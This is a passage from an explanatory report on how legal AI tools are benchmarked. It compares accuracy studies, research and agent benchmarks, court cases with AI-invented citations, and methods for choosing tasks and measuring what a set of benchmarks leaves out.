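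Both numbers could be correct. Magesh and colleagues wrote their queries to find weaknesses in the tools, so their error rate is likely to be higher than a law firm would see on a typical day. Thomson Reuters may have used more ordinary or easier questions, or a looser definition of an error. Guha and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can tell, because only the academic researchers published how they built their test. Both results are for older versions of the products and are now mainly useful for showing how much two error rates for one tool can differ.

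### How lawyers did on the same questions

Unlike those two studies, a report that Vals AI published in October 2025 also shows how often lawyers were wrong, and they scored lower than the AI tools. Vals AI gave the same 210 research questions to three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The questions ranged from confirming a statutory definition to surveying the law of all 50 states. The lawyers came from a US firm, had experience in legal research and worked without generative AI, according to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

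According to LawSites, a legal technology blog, the lawyers averaged 71% for accuracy, compared with 79% for Midpage, 80% for both Alexi and ChatGPT, and 81% for Counsel Stack. The AI products beat the lawyers on 15 of 21 question types. They took seconds or minutes per question, while the lawyers took about 23 minutes on average.

When a use has no published score, the model's performance at it is unknown and may turn out to be good. Suppose a lawyer had refused to use ChatGPT for research earlier that year because the published scores didn't cover it. The lawyer would have been right about the gap in the scores, but wrong to conclude that ChatGPT must be worse than a human researcher, at least for questions like these.

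The report also found weaknesses in the AI products. ChatGPT scored 70% for the quality of its sources, against an average of 76% for the legal products, which have access to proprietary databases. The AI products lost 11 points on average when a question involved several states. The lawyers did better on about a third of the question types, especially those that required distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting authorities. An accuracy of 80% also means that one answer in five was wrong, although the lawyers gave more wrong answers.

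The largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, didn't take part. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the study wasn't designed for enterprise tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* promotes a different Vals study, in which its CoCounsel product beat other vendors at tasks such as summarizing documents. Because vendors can withdraw when they dislike their results, the published averages may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole, though this doesn't affect the result for ChatGPT.

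The scores are also getting old, because models have improved a great deal since the tests. Vals AI ran them in the first three weeks of July 2025, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

### Scores on open research and file work in 2026

For current models, the most direct evidence on legal research comes from Legal Research Bench, a benchmark of attorney-written questions that Vals AI published. The scores come from 208 questions that the evaluators keep private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Models can search the web and a database of US case law, and have up to three hours per question.

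In one public example, a Virginia trucking company chooses two refrigerated trailers, and a finance company buys them and leases them to it. The compressors fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honoring its warranty. The question is whether the trucking company can stop paying the finance company. It can't, because Virginia law makes payments on this kind of lease unconditional once the customer has accepted the goods. For each question, lawyers list the points a correct answer must contain, with an average of 9.35 points per question. An answer passes only if a judge model, GPT 5.4, finds all of them. Vals AI compared this judge with panels of three human experts. The judge agreed with the majority 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for individual experts.

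On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.77%, or 116 of the 208 questions. Three models tied for second with 115. With so few questions, the usual margin of error is almost seven points either way, so the order of the top places means little. Small choices in the setup can also change a score. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a request, another Claude model answered instead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) calculates that Fable's score would drop from 55.29% to 54.33% if those answers counted as failures.

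Many models have scores on both LegalBench and Legal Research Bench, so the results show how well one predicts the other. General ability shows up in both, as the top three models on LegalBench are all in the top nine on Legal Research Bench. Below the top three, the rankings agree less. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same on LegalBench (87.40% and 86.97%), but 20.67% and 55.29% on Legal Research Bench. Ling 3.0 Flash answered 79.69% of LegalBench correctly but passed none of the research questions.

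The models that fell behind may know as much law as the others but be worse at looking things up. On the trailer question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used its tools 19 times, fewer than any of the 12 other models in the comparison. But searching more doesn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 174 times on the same question, and its overall score is 15.87%. A lawyer couldn't have told from LegalBench which models had the missing skill, whatever it is.

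The averages on Legal Research Bench also hide large differences between areas of law. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 48.08% of the questions overall, but 80% of those on health law and 14% of those on family law. The family law score is based on only 22 questions, of which the model passed three, but family law also has the lowest average across all models, 15.9%, compared with 48.8% for health law. A divorce lawyer therefore has good reason to be more careful with these models than the overall scores would warrant.

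Vals AI also broke down the results of 14 models, most of them now a generation old, by question type. All 14 did worse on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as courts that disagree. They passed 20.7% of these, compared with 28.4% of all questions. This fits the 2025 report, in which lawyers still outperformed AI on such questions. The models passed 27.3% of questions about whether a rule is still in force, close to their overall rate. This is somewhat encouraging, because outdated law was a notable weakness of the older research tools.

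The lowest scores come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model turns a folder of client files into a finished document. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported in May that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. A different model led in each of three groups of practice areas, so they concluded that no single model is best for all legal work. That may well be true, but the evidence is weak. The private test set has 120 tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* leaderboard. If Harvey used the same set in May, GPT-5.5 led one of the groups after completing only two or three tasks in total.

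By November 19, 2026, the top score had risen to 27.08%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but not all of it, because the test had also changed. Harvey had removed 17 criteria that were impossible to meet, and Vals AI had changed the software around the models so that long tasks no longer failed when they overflowed the model's memory. Vals AI warns against comparing the new scores with its earlier ones.

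### Do scores fall as tests get more realistic?

Gemini 4 Argon has a score on all three tests:

| Test | What the model produces | Can it search for law? | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Usually a one-word answer or a choice | No | The right answer | 88.30% |
| Legal Research Bench | A researched answer with sources | Yes | Every required point, 9.35 on average | 54.81% |
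| Legal Agent Benchmark | Finished documents from client files | No | Every criterion, often more than 50 | 27.08% |

The tests in these rows differ in more than how closely they resemble a lawyer's real work, so the scores alone don't establish that models do worse on more realistic tests. If that were established, a lawyer could discount any score from an artificial test.

The number of things a model must get right at once also rises across the three tests, from one to about nine to more than fifty. Under all-pass grading, that alone would lower the score, even if the tests were equally realistic. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30% of the individual criteria on the Legal Agent Benchmark, which is higher than its LegalBench score. With partial credit, the Legal Agent Benchmark changes from the model's lowest result to its highest.

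Which kind of grading is fairer depends on what the lawyer does with the answer. Vals AI defends all-pass grading because a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one if it reads well but leaves out something critical. That danger is serious for anyone who files the answer as it is. Toulme found that many partly correct answers still help. If the analysis is slightly off but the main cases are right, a lawyer has a head start on the research. Her team judged answers unhelpful when they met less than 60% of the criteria. A lawyer who checks everything can learn more from the share of answers that meet that threshold than from an all-pass rate.

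Tests also vary in difficulty. In July 2025, AI products scored about 80% on realistic research questions in the Vals report. In November 2026, much stronger models scored at most 56% on Legal Research Bench, which also consists of realistic research questions. The newer test must therefore have harder questions, stricter grading or both.

Access to search could also raise or lower a model's score. Without it, a model has to rely on memory for any law that isn't in the files, which lowers its score on tasks where the law matters. Harvey added search to its research benchmark partly because testing a model without it would understate what the model can do. But a model with search can fail in new ways, such as picking the wrong case from a list of results, and evaluators who provide search expect the model to cite sources.

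Some tests are hard on purpose. For the research version of BigLaw Bench, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI looked for problems about US case law that leading models couldn't solve even with web search. They required the problems to be realistic and rejected obscure ones that no lawyer would care about. One sample task is to assess whether the buyer of a company manipulated its results to avoid a later payment to the seller. Toulme's announcement contains no scores, but low ones wouldn't be surprising. Suppose a model can solve 950 out of 1,000 realistic research problems, and an evaluator builds a test from the other 50. The model will score 0%, although it solves 95% of the problems that lawyers would bring to it. Harvey wants the test for tracking progress on hard problems, and such a test is good for that, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

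There is also some evidence against the rule. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test by Thomson Reuters of its own product, CoCounsel Legal. The 50 tasks would take a lawyer six hours on average, which makes them about as realistic as any in these tests. In one, a client has received an antitrust complaint, and the tool has to research the law and write a memo on possible defenses. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, and experienced attorneys preferred its work to the original expert-written answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. The expert's answer was at least as good on the rest, and the result should be discounted somewhat because the company chose the tasks and sells the product. Still, such a result would be very unlikely if these systems always did their worst on realistic work.

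None of these tests isolates the effect of realism, which would require giving the same models realistic and simplified versions of the same tasks, with the same tools and grading. For now, a lawyer can't estimate how a model will perform in practice by subtracting a standard amount from its LegalBench score. The gap was 30 points for Claude Opus 5 and 80 for Ling 3.0 Flash, and much of it depends on how strict the grading is.

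### Invented cases in court filings

Court records show what happened when people used these tools in actual litigation. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

Many others have followed. Guha and colleagues' article, submitted in May 2025, mentions more than 120 documented cases in which AI made up citations or law. When the article came out in July 2026, Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quoted Daniel Ho, a law professor who co-wrote the article, putting the number at over 1,700.

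These cases show that invented authorities can get past the people who sign the filings, but they don't show how often this happens. We can't calculate the rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 10,000, the 1,700 with invented material would be 17% of them, but if there were 10 million, the rate would be 0.017%. Magesh and colleagues counted more than 25 federal judges who, by May 2024, had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, but those orders cover only a small part of the court system.

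The 1,700 isn't a complete count of errors either. It leaves out fabrications that lawyers caught before filing or that nobody has noticed yet, and it probably misses many subtler mistakes. Alexander points out that a made-up case is fairly easy to recognize once someone looks it up. A real case that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder to spot, because the reader has to read the case and compare it with the sentence.

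The growth from 120 to 1,700 also doesn't show that the tools have become less reliable. Lawyers use AI more than they did, and judges and opposing counsel now know to look for invented cases. The count is a running total, so it can't fall even if the models improve. If the error rate fell by half while the number of AI-assisted filings grew tenfold, courts would still receive five times as many filings with invented law.

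## How evaluators choose which tasks to test

Gemini 4 Argon got three very different legal scores because three groups of evaluators had made different choices before testing it. An evaluator has to decide whom the test is for, which tasks and items to include, how to grade the answers, which systems to run and what to publish. Most of these choices have a sensible practical reason, but many also narrow the range of work the score covers.

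### Whom the test serves

Benchmarks started as a tool for buying computers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to 1962, when a company began publishing reports on how different machines handled a set of prototype tasks. The reports saved buyers from comparing every vendor's features. By 1976, to help it choose computers, the US government was using standard mock programs for jobs like file management and word processing.

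From the mid-1980s, the US defense research agency DARPA funded competitions in which AI researchers working on speech recognition and translation attempted shared tasks with the same data and a common referee. The researchers could now check their progress every hour instead of about twice a year.

Once several years' worth of models have scores on a benchmark, changing its tasks breaks the comparison between new models and older ones. Researchers therefore have a good reason to leave the tasks alone, even after people start using models for other work. LegalBench, for example, leaves out long documents, and anyone who uses it to compare a 2026 model with a 2023 one has to accept that omission.

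A buyer needs a test that resembles their own work, whether or not older models were tested on it. Raji and colleagues defined a benchmark partly by whether researchers had adopted it to compare methods. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced that part with one about users making decisions. Under the new definition, an evaluator has to consider what a lawyer will conclude from the score.

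### Tasks that are easy to get

The easiest way to choose tasks is to use existing data. GLUE, a well-known suite of language tests from 2018, was built partly this way. Its creators informally surveyed their colleagues and got 30 proposals. They dropped the ones that had licensing problems or complicated formats, or that models already did too well on. All the remaining tasks involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences.

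GLUE's creators presented it as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues object that it barely covered negation, or what speakers mean beyond their literal words. They call such collections of tasks "samples of convenience".

As with the research version of BigLaw Bench, leaving out tasks that models already did well made GLUE better for tracking progress, but could make models look worse than they were in everyday use.

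Evaluators in law also tend to choose tasks for which data already exists. Court opinions are public, so evaluators can easily test whether a model recognizes a sentence that overrules an earlier case, but a client's question and the memo that answered it are normally confidential. Guha and colleagues note that many legal benchmarks repurpose existing datasets in ways that don't closely resemble legal practice.

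### Starting from a list of possible tasks

In 2022, Stanford researchers published Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which began by classifying what could be tested. They then chose 16 core scenarios and seven things to measure in each, including accuracy, bias and efficiency. They measured 87.5% of the combinations and listed what was missing, such as question answering in neglected dialects of English. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios. The researchers raised this to 96% by running 30 models.

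HELM's scores are now out of date, but its method is still useful. Unlike a convenience sample, it lets an evaluator publish a full list of tasks, including those it didn't test, so a lawyer can look up legal research and see that it wasn't tested.

The list can still omit tasks that its authors never thought of, though automated methods like the one Bohacek and colleagues used may catch some of them. A coarse list can also make coverage look better than it is. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorts 452 public benchmarks by the 41 general work activities in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them, and the other 17 are physical and managerial activities. One of the 24, "Developing Objectives and Strategies", counts as covered because of only two benchmarks, one of which is the bar exam.

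*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) distinguishes a scope boundary from an evaluation gap. Suppose a test asks for a legal memo with citations, but the grader never checks the citations. This is a scope boundary if the evaluator has declared citations out of scope, because a reader then knows to check them separately. Otherwise it is an evaluation gap, and a reader may assume that a high score covers citations too. Such judgments aren't easy. Two of the researchers separately described three benchmarks and fully agreed on only 7 of 12 entries.

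### Sampling by occupation

OpenAI's GDPval takes its tasks from the job market. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose them in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. Within each sector, they looked for occupations that are mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled each O\*NET task in an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance.
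3. From those, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay, which gave 44 in all, including lawyers.
4. They recruited professionals, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write tasks based on their own work.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation. The public subset has 220, or five per occupation.

This method makes it hard to overlook an important profession, but it covers much less of the work within each one. The public subset covers 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or about 14%, and includes only five tasks for lawyers.

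Patwardhan and colleagues also say they left out physical work and tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication with other people. These are reasonable limits for a first version, but they exclude a lot of legal research. Lawyers often search proprietary databases, client files are full of personal information, and a lawyer may have to talk to the client to work out what the question is.

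GDPval's prompts also give the model the full context of each task. To see how much this helped, the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts. A lawyer who types a brief question may therefore get worse results than GDPval suggests.

*ORQA* (2026) provides a rough check on GDPval's results for lawyers. It tests whether models can identify the specific provision that applies to a professional question without looking it up. Fifteen models averaged 42.2% on the questions for lawyers, although models win at least half of GDPval's comparisons with lawyers. The pattern was reversed for nurse practitioners, where models had a GDPval win rate below 25% but scored 82.8% on ORQA. Writing a good legal document and recalling the governing rule may well be separate skills,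 but this evidence is weak because ORQA has only six questions for lawyers.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) extends this approach with 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. The typical new task comes with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. According to the paper, the new set is not weighted by GDP, so an average over it wouldn't represent the economy.

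The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean version with 170 tasks from 58 occupations. One task is to check a law firm's advertising against the rules, citing the statute and article behind every judgment. This is closer to legal research than most office work is, but the test averages only about three tasks per occupation.

*DAYJOB* (2026) asks models to produce finished work, such as appeal letters, credit memos and audit workpapers, from many kinds of records. Many of its healthcare tasks involve insurers, pharmacies and compliance, areas that an evaluator who thinks of healthcare as diagnosis might easily leave out.

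### Sampling from usage records

An evaluator can also look at what people ask models to do. More than a billion people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), its leading uses are practical guidance, writing and looking for information.

It's hard to find out how much of this use is legal work. The newest data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), was updated on October 26 and covers messages up to September 2026. Its charts show no share for legal work, and its breakdown by work activity is available only as a download. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations by what they produce, such as explanations (17%) or documents and reports (15%), so a legal memo is counted with other documents.

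The closest figure for legal use comes from a sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Anthropic found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 38,000 of them, and legal questions were one of nine categories of these requests. Personal legal guidance therefore made up less than 6% of the sample. That figure excludes people who asked about the law in general terms.

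Even if evaluators knew a task's exact share of messages, it could be a poor guide to what a test should include. The share of users who do a task differs from the task's share of messages, as TechInformed explains in its report on an OpenAI paper about organizations. A large share of active users did some legal work with ChatGPT. Suppose 30% of users ask one legal question a week, and the average user sends 50 messages a week. Legal questions would make up 0.6% of messages, and a 500-item test sampled from those messages would contain about three legal questions.

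Frequency also doesn't measure the consequences of a wrong answer. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, outside researchers report that more than half of the Claude conversations they studied involved consequential tasks, ones that affect other people or are hard to undo. People were most likely to bring such tasks when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. An evaluator who samples by frequency would have to give these questions extra weight.

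The tasks that appear in a usage sample also depend on when it was taken. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common among Claude users as on an average day in May. Anthropic used to sample a single week, which could easily have missed such a peak, but now samples continuously. Usage also changes over longer periods. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic on Claude's website to 19% in three months. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the number of people in legal work who use its Codex agent each week through enterprise accounts has grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold growth in engineering. The legal group may have started out tiny, but a test based on last winter's records would hardly have included it.

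Client confidentiality creates a bigger gap in the usage data. OpenAI's data on individual use excludes enterprise accounts, and the Anthropic data that went to outside researchers excluded customers on Team and Enterprise plans. Law firms are likely to have these kinds of plans. The records may therefore include many questions from tenants about their deposits but very little of the research that associates do for motions.

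Usage records also can't show what people would do with a model if they trusted it more. Patwardhan and colleagues give this as a reason to sample by occupation, which can cover work where few people use AI yet.

For legal research, occupations seem the best starting point for choosing tasks, because they cover law firm work that usage records miss. The evaluator would then need to test far more than five tasks and publish a list of the kinds of legal work still missing. Usage records could add the questions that people without a lawyer ask.

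### Items, grading and the cost of experts

After choosing a task, the evaluator needs specific test items, and the cost of experts becomes a serious limit. The average GDPval task represents about $391 of work at median wages, so having a professional do all 1,320 tasks once would cost about $517,000. That excludes the cost of human reviews, which averaged five per task.

Law is especially hard to test because the right answer depends on the place and the date. Guha and colleagues give the example of eviction, where state and local rules both apply, so a thorough test might need separate questions for every county, every year. The US has more than 3,000 counties, so fifty questions for each would come to over 150,000, and someone would have to recheck them all each year. Few evaluators could do this, so they test a handful of places or stick to federal law.

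Grading also takes a lot of expert time. For GDPval, experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The researchers ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, at over an hour each, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

Evaluators therefore have a strong incentive to choose tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI built an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time. The automatic grader couldn't reliably handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access, so an evaluator who relied on it would have to drop them. Internet access matters in legal research because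 a grader without it can't follow a link to check whether a case exists. One way around this kind of problem is to use a judge like the one in *DAYJOB*, a language model that can act in the same software environment to verify the work.

Evaluators may also keep the task but grade something easier. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but worked poorly in practice. In some of the legal cases, the systems produced fluent citations that didn't lead to valid authority. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate a problem, so the collection can't show how common it is. But it's easy to see how it happens in law. Guha and colleagues point out that there is no accepted measure of a good contract and that the persuasiveness of a brief may depend on the judge.

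### Which systems to run and what to publish

Every extra system adds to the cost of grading, so evaluators tend to test the best-known ones. This leaves users of smaller products with no information. In law, access is also a problem because most legal AI companies sell only to institutions such as law firms, so an academic can't just sign up and run a test.

A developer with a stake in the result can influence what gets tested. Guha and colleagues cite an analysis of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The analysis found that some favored companies could privately test many versions of a model and release only the best one. Google once reported that its Gemini model beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after prompting Gemini in a nonstandard way. When outside evaluators ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

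Finally, evaluators choose how much to publish. If they release the test items, outsiders can check what the items cover, but developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. If the items stay private, the scores remain meaningful for longer, but readers have to rely on the benchmark's label to know what it covers. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haiku, in which case a high score would not show that a model can write haiku well.

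### Who could test legal tools broadly?

Guha and colleagues considered four kinds of organization that might run public tests of legal AI and concluded that none has the necessary combination of money, expertise and incentives.

| Who runs the test | Advantages | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell legal AI | Money, technical skill, access to their own product | They profit from good results, and confidentiality can hide how clients use the product |
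| Law firms and other buyers | They know the real work and can test under real conditions | Knowing which tool is best is an advantage over competitors, so they keep it private |
| Academics and independent groups | Technical rigor and no product to sell | Little money, limited access to products and legal data, little knowledge of actual use |
| Courts, bar associations and government agencies | A public mandate to cover everyone's needs | Little technical expertise or funding |

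A company can get a good score without cheating by defining the task narrowly, picking easier examples or reporting only the average. Paxton AI's easy citator test and Thomson Reuters' unpublished internal one show how much freedom companies have to make such choices.

Academics get credit for publishing a new benchmark but very little for rerunning an existing one on current products. Models change every few months, so if nobody repeats a test, its results soon describe products that no longer exist.

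Guha and colleagues suggest different solutions for different budgets. With a large budget, an independent body could regularly test legal tools on private data, as the US standards agency NIST has done with face recognition since 1994. With a smaller one, a consortium could divide the work according to its members' strengths, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the test, and law firms supplying money and legal expertise. The cheapest option is research grants for narrow tests, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer, because they are least able to check an answer.

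The analysis is an argument from incentives, with examples, and is already slightly out of date. Guha and colleagues wrote that no public benchmark existed for answering legal research questions, but Legal Research Bench now tests this. Vals AI, which runs it, falls outside the four categories of evaluator because it tests AI as a business but doesn't sell legal research software. It has solved some of the problems, such as how to keep the questions private while publishing examples. It hasn't solved the problem of access, since the largest vendors were absent from its 2025 study.

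### An audit of 26 benchmarks

Some tests outside law also cover less than advertised. McGregor and colleagues examined 26 popular benchmarks, none specific to law, and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision. They also listed 196 steps evaluators could take to reduce those risks. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark credit for each step its creators have taken.

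Each problem starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and its risk is the likelihood times the severity. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8. The creators of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, limit how often developers can run it, and BenchRisk counts this as a 70% cut in likelihood. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark without such a limit, earns none. If creators take several steps against the same problem, each step reduces the remaining risk.

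The points go into five scores from 0 to 100, for comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity. A score of 100 means the benchmark's creators have dealt with every known risk of that kind. No benchmark got more than 59 for comprehensiveness. One problem in this category is a task defined too broadly for the test to cover reasonably well. McGregor and colleagues found no step to reduce this problem for 16 of the 26 benchmarks.

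A benchmark's creators can fix this by claiming less, without testing more. For example, a haiku test presented as a test of "creative writing" is too narrow, but renaming it a haiku test solves the problem. A high score for comprehensiveness therefore means that the benchmark covers what its creators claim it tests, so a lawyer can't take it as a sign that the benchmark covers legal work.

These scores depend heavily on judgment. Experts estimated how severe each problem is and how much each step helps. To see whether different people would score a benchmark alike, five of the researchers separately judged which of the 196 steps the creators of BBQ, the social bias test, had taken. All five agreed on 117 of them. Their kappa was 0.53, usually called moderate agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the published scores, a second reviewer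 checked each judgment and the two discussed any differences, which should have removed some errors. Still, another team might well count 14 or 18 benchmarks instead of 16.

The researchers also have a stake in some of the results. Three of the 26 benchmarks share an author with BenchRisk, and one of those, AILuminate, came first with a mean score of 74, ahead of the runner-up's 61. Its lead has an innocent explanation, since its creators designed it to inform business decisions, which is what BenchRisk rewards. The other two came seventh and twelfth, so the researchers don't seem to have consistently favored their own work. McGregor and colleagues' plan for future versions is more worrying, because it would let benchmark creators report which steps they have taken without having to provide evidence. Although creators know their own tests best, they also have the most to gain from a high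 score.

### Can any benchmark be general?

Raji and colleagues think evaluators can't solve the problem of breadth by adding tasks. Their paper takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for carrots and one for things you find on a wall. At the end, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

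Raji and colleagues argue that every dataset is finite and comes from a particular time, place and point of view, so it can't stand for "language understanding" or "vision" as a whole. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that seemed to cover the visual world, drew 45% of its images from the US and only about 1% each from China and India. They conclude that benchmarks should test specific tasks in a stated context, and that researchers should study broader abilities with other methods, such as analyzing a system's errors or searching for inputs that make it fail.

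This claim dates from 2021, and part of it now looks too strong. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a finite set of tests can show something about general ability, even if its creators chose the tasks haphazardly. However, good scores on those tests can't guarantee that a model will do well on an untested task.

Many evaluators would reply that they never meant their benchmarks to certify a model for any particular use. Narrow, public, unchanging tests have helped research a great deal. Raji and colleagues themselves say the deep learning boom would not have been possible without ImageNet. McGregor and colleagues agree that benchmarks can be groundbreaking for science but unfit for real-world decisions, and they don't want every benchmark to follow their advice. For example, keeping test items secret would make scores more trustworthy for buyers but slow down researchers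 who want to learn from a model's mistakes.

This is a good defense of the people who build research benchmarks, but a weaker one of companies that use the scores to promote their products. In January 2021, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, the company called the result an important milestone toward general AI. SuperGLUE consisted of eight language tasks in English, and its creators can fairly say that they never tested legal research. But a developer that presents such a score as a sign of general ability is making a broader claim, and a lawyer is entitled to ask it for the evidence.

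## Measuring what a set of benchmarks leaves out

If a developer gives a lawyer a long list of benchmarks, the lawyer still needs to know what the list leaves out. The simplest way to find out is to draw a grid, with tasks as rows and the conditions under which a model might do them as columns. Each benchmark goes in the cells it tests, and the cells left blank are the gaps.

Here is a small grid for the three legal tests on which Gemini 4 Argon got such different scores:

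| Step of legal research | Model has no search | Model can search |
|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Legal Agent Benchmark, in part | |
| Find authority | LegalBench, 1 task | Legal Research Bench |
| Check that it is still good law | LegalBench, 1 task | Legal Research Bench |
| Read it correctly | LegalBench, 119 tasks; Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal Research Bench |
| Cite it | LegalBench, 1 task | Legal Research Bench |

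The blank cell is for turning a client's story into a legal question and then researching it. Legal Research Bench doesn't fill it because the attorneys who wrote the items had already framed the legal questions.

A filled cell can represent very little testing. LegalBench counts in the row for checking whether a case is still good law because of its overruling task, which uses single sentences. A coarse grid also hides gaps, since any of the three tests would fill a single row called "law". If the search column had a separate entry for each state, the 208 private questions in Legal Research Bench would average about four per state. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) lists legal benchmarks by task, source, size, metric, language and country, and could be a starting point for a larger legal grid.

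### Many languages, few tasks

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built a much larger grid from 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They used a language model to extract details such as each dataset's languages and task types, and checked these against the original papers. They then grouped the tests into 15 types of task, and the languages by how much data exists for them.

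Low-resource languages are tested on far fewer types of task than well-resourced ones, even though 65% of the languages counted are in the two groups with the least data. In the grid, the ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 task types, while the 160 low-resource languages typically have tests for only one to three. In the group with the least data, translation accounts for 29% of the entries and classification (such as deciding whether a review is positive) for another 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following get about 1% each. A developer that tested only translation in one of these languages could still truthfully say that it had tested its model in that language.

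The coverage in some of the filled cells is also weaker than it looks. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56% of the entries were translated from English. A legal question translated perfectly into Hindi could still be about American courts.

Even when a test exists, a developer may not have run it. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 23 recent model releases and found that 35% reported no multilingual dataset. A buyer therefore needs a grid of the results published for a specific model, which will have more blanks than a grid of all existing tests.

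### Letting a model fill in the grid

Placing tens of thousands of items by hand is slow. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to match tasks to occupations and skills in O\*NET. They sampled the tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total. Two people checked 90 examples and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

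The researchers define coverage as the share of categories that at least one task matches. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. Having more tasks did little to increase a benchmark's coverage. WebShop, a shopping test with 12,251 tasks, covered 8.7% of the domains, while the 220 public tasks in GDPval covered 47.8%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% of legal work is digital, but it accounted for only 0.3% of the benchmark examples they matched to a domain. Most of the benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers.

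The coverage figures are also generous. The published domain percentages all correspond to whole numbers of O\*NET's 23 broad job families (56.5% is 13 of 23), so one matching task was apparently enough to count a whole family as covered. A model tested on one legal task would get the same credit as one tested on a thousand. Wang and colleagues also caution that a task can be relevant to a job without capturing its realistic scope and complexity.

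Classifying a test by where its items came from can also put it in the wrong cell. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) rates benchmarks on eight aspects of how people and models interact. It credits Chatbot Arena with four of them and Arena-Hard, which uses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, with one. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations and includes their earlier turns, but it grades only a single reply against a checklist. Similarly, a test built from real conversations between lawyers and clients wouldn't cover follow-up questions if it graded only one answer.

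### Taking the rows from inside a model

All these grids depend on someone thinking of the right rows. In December 2025, Bohacek and colleagues released a method called Competency Gaps (paper revised in 2026), which takes the rows from a language model's internal representations.

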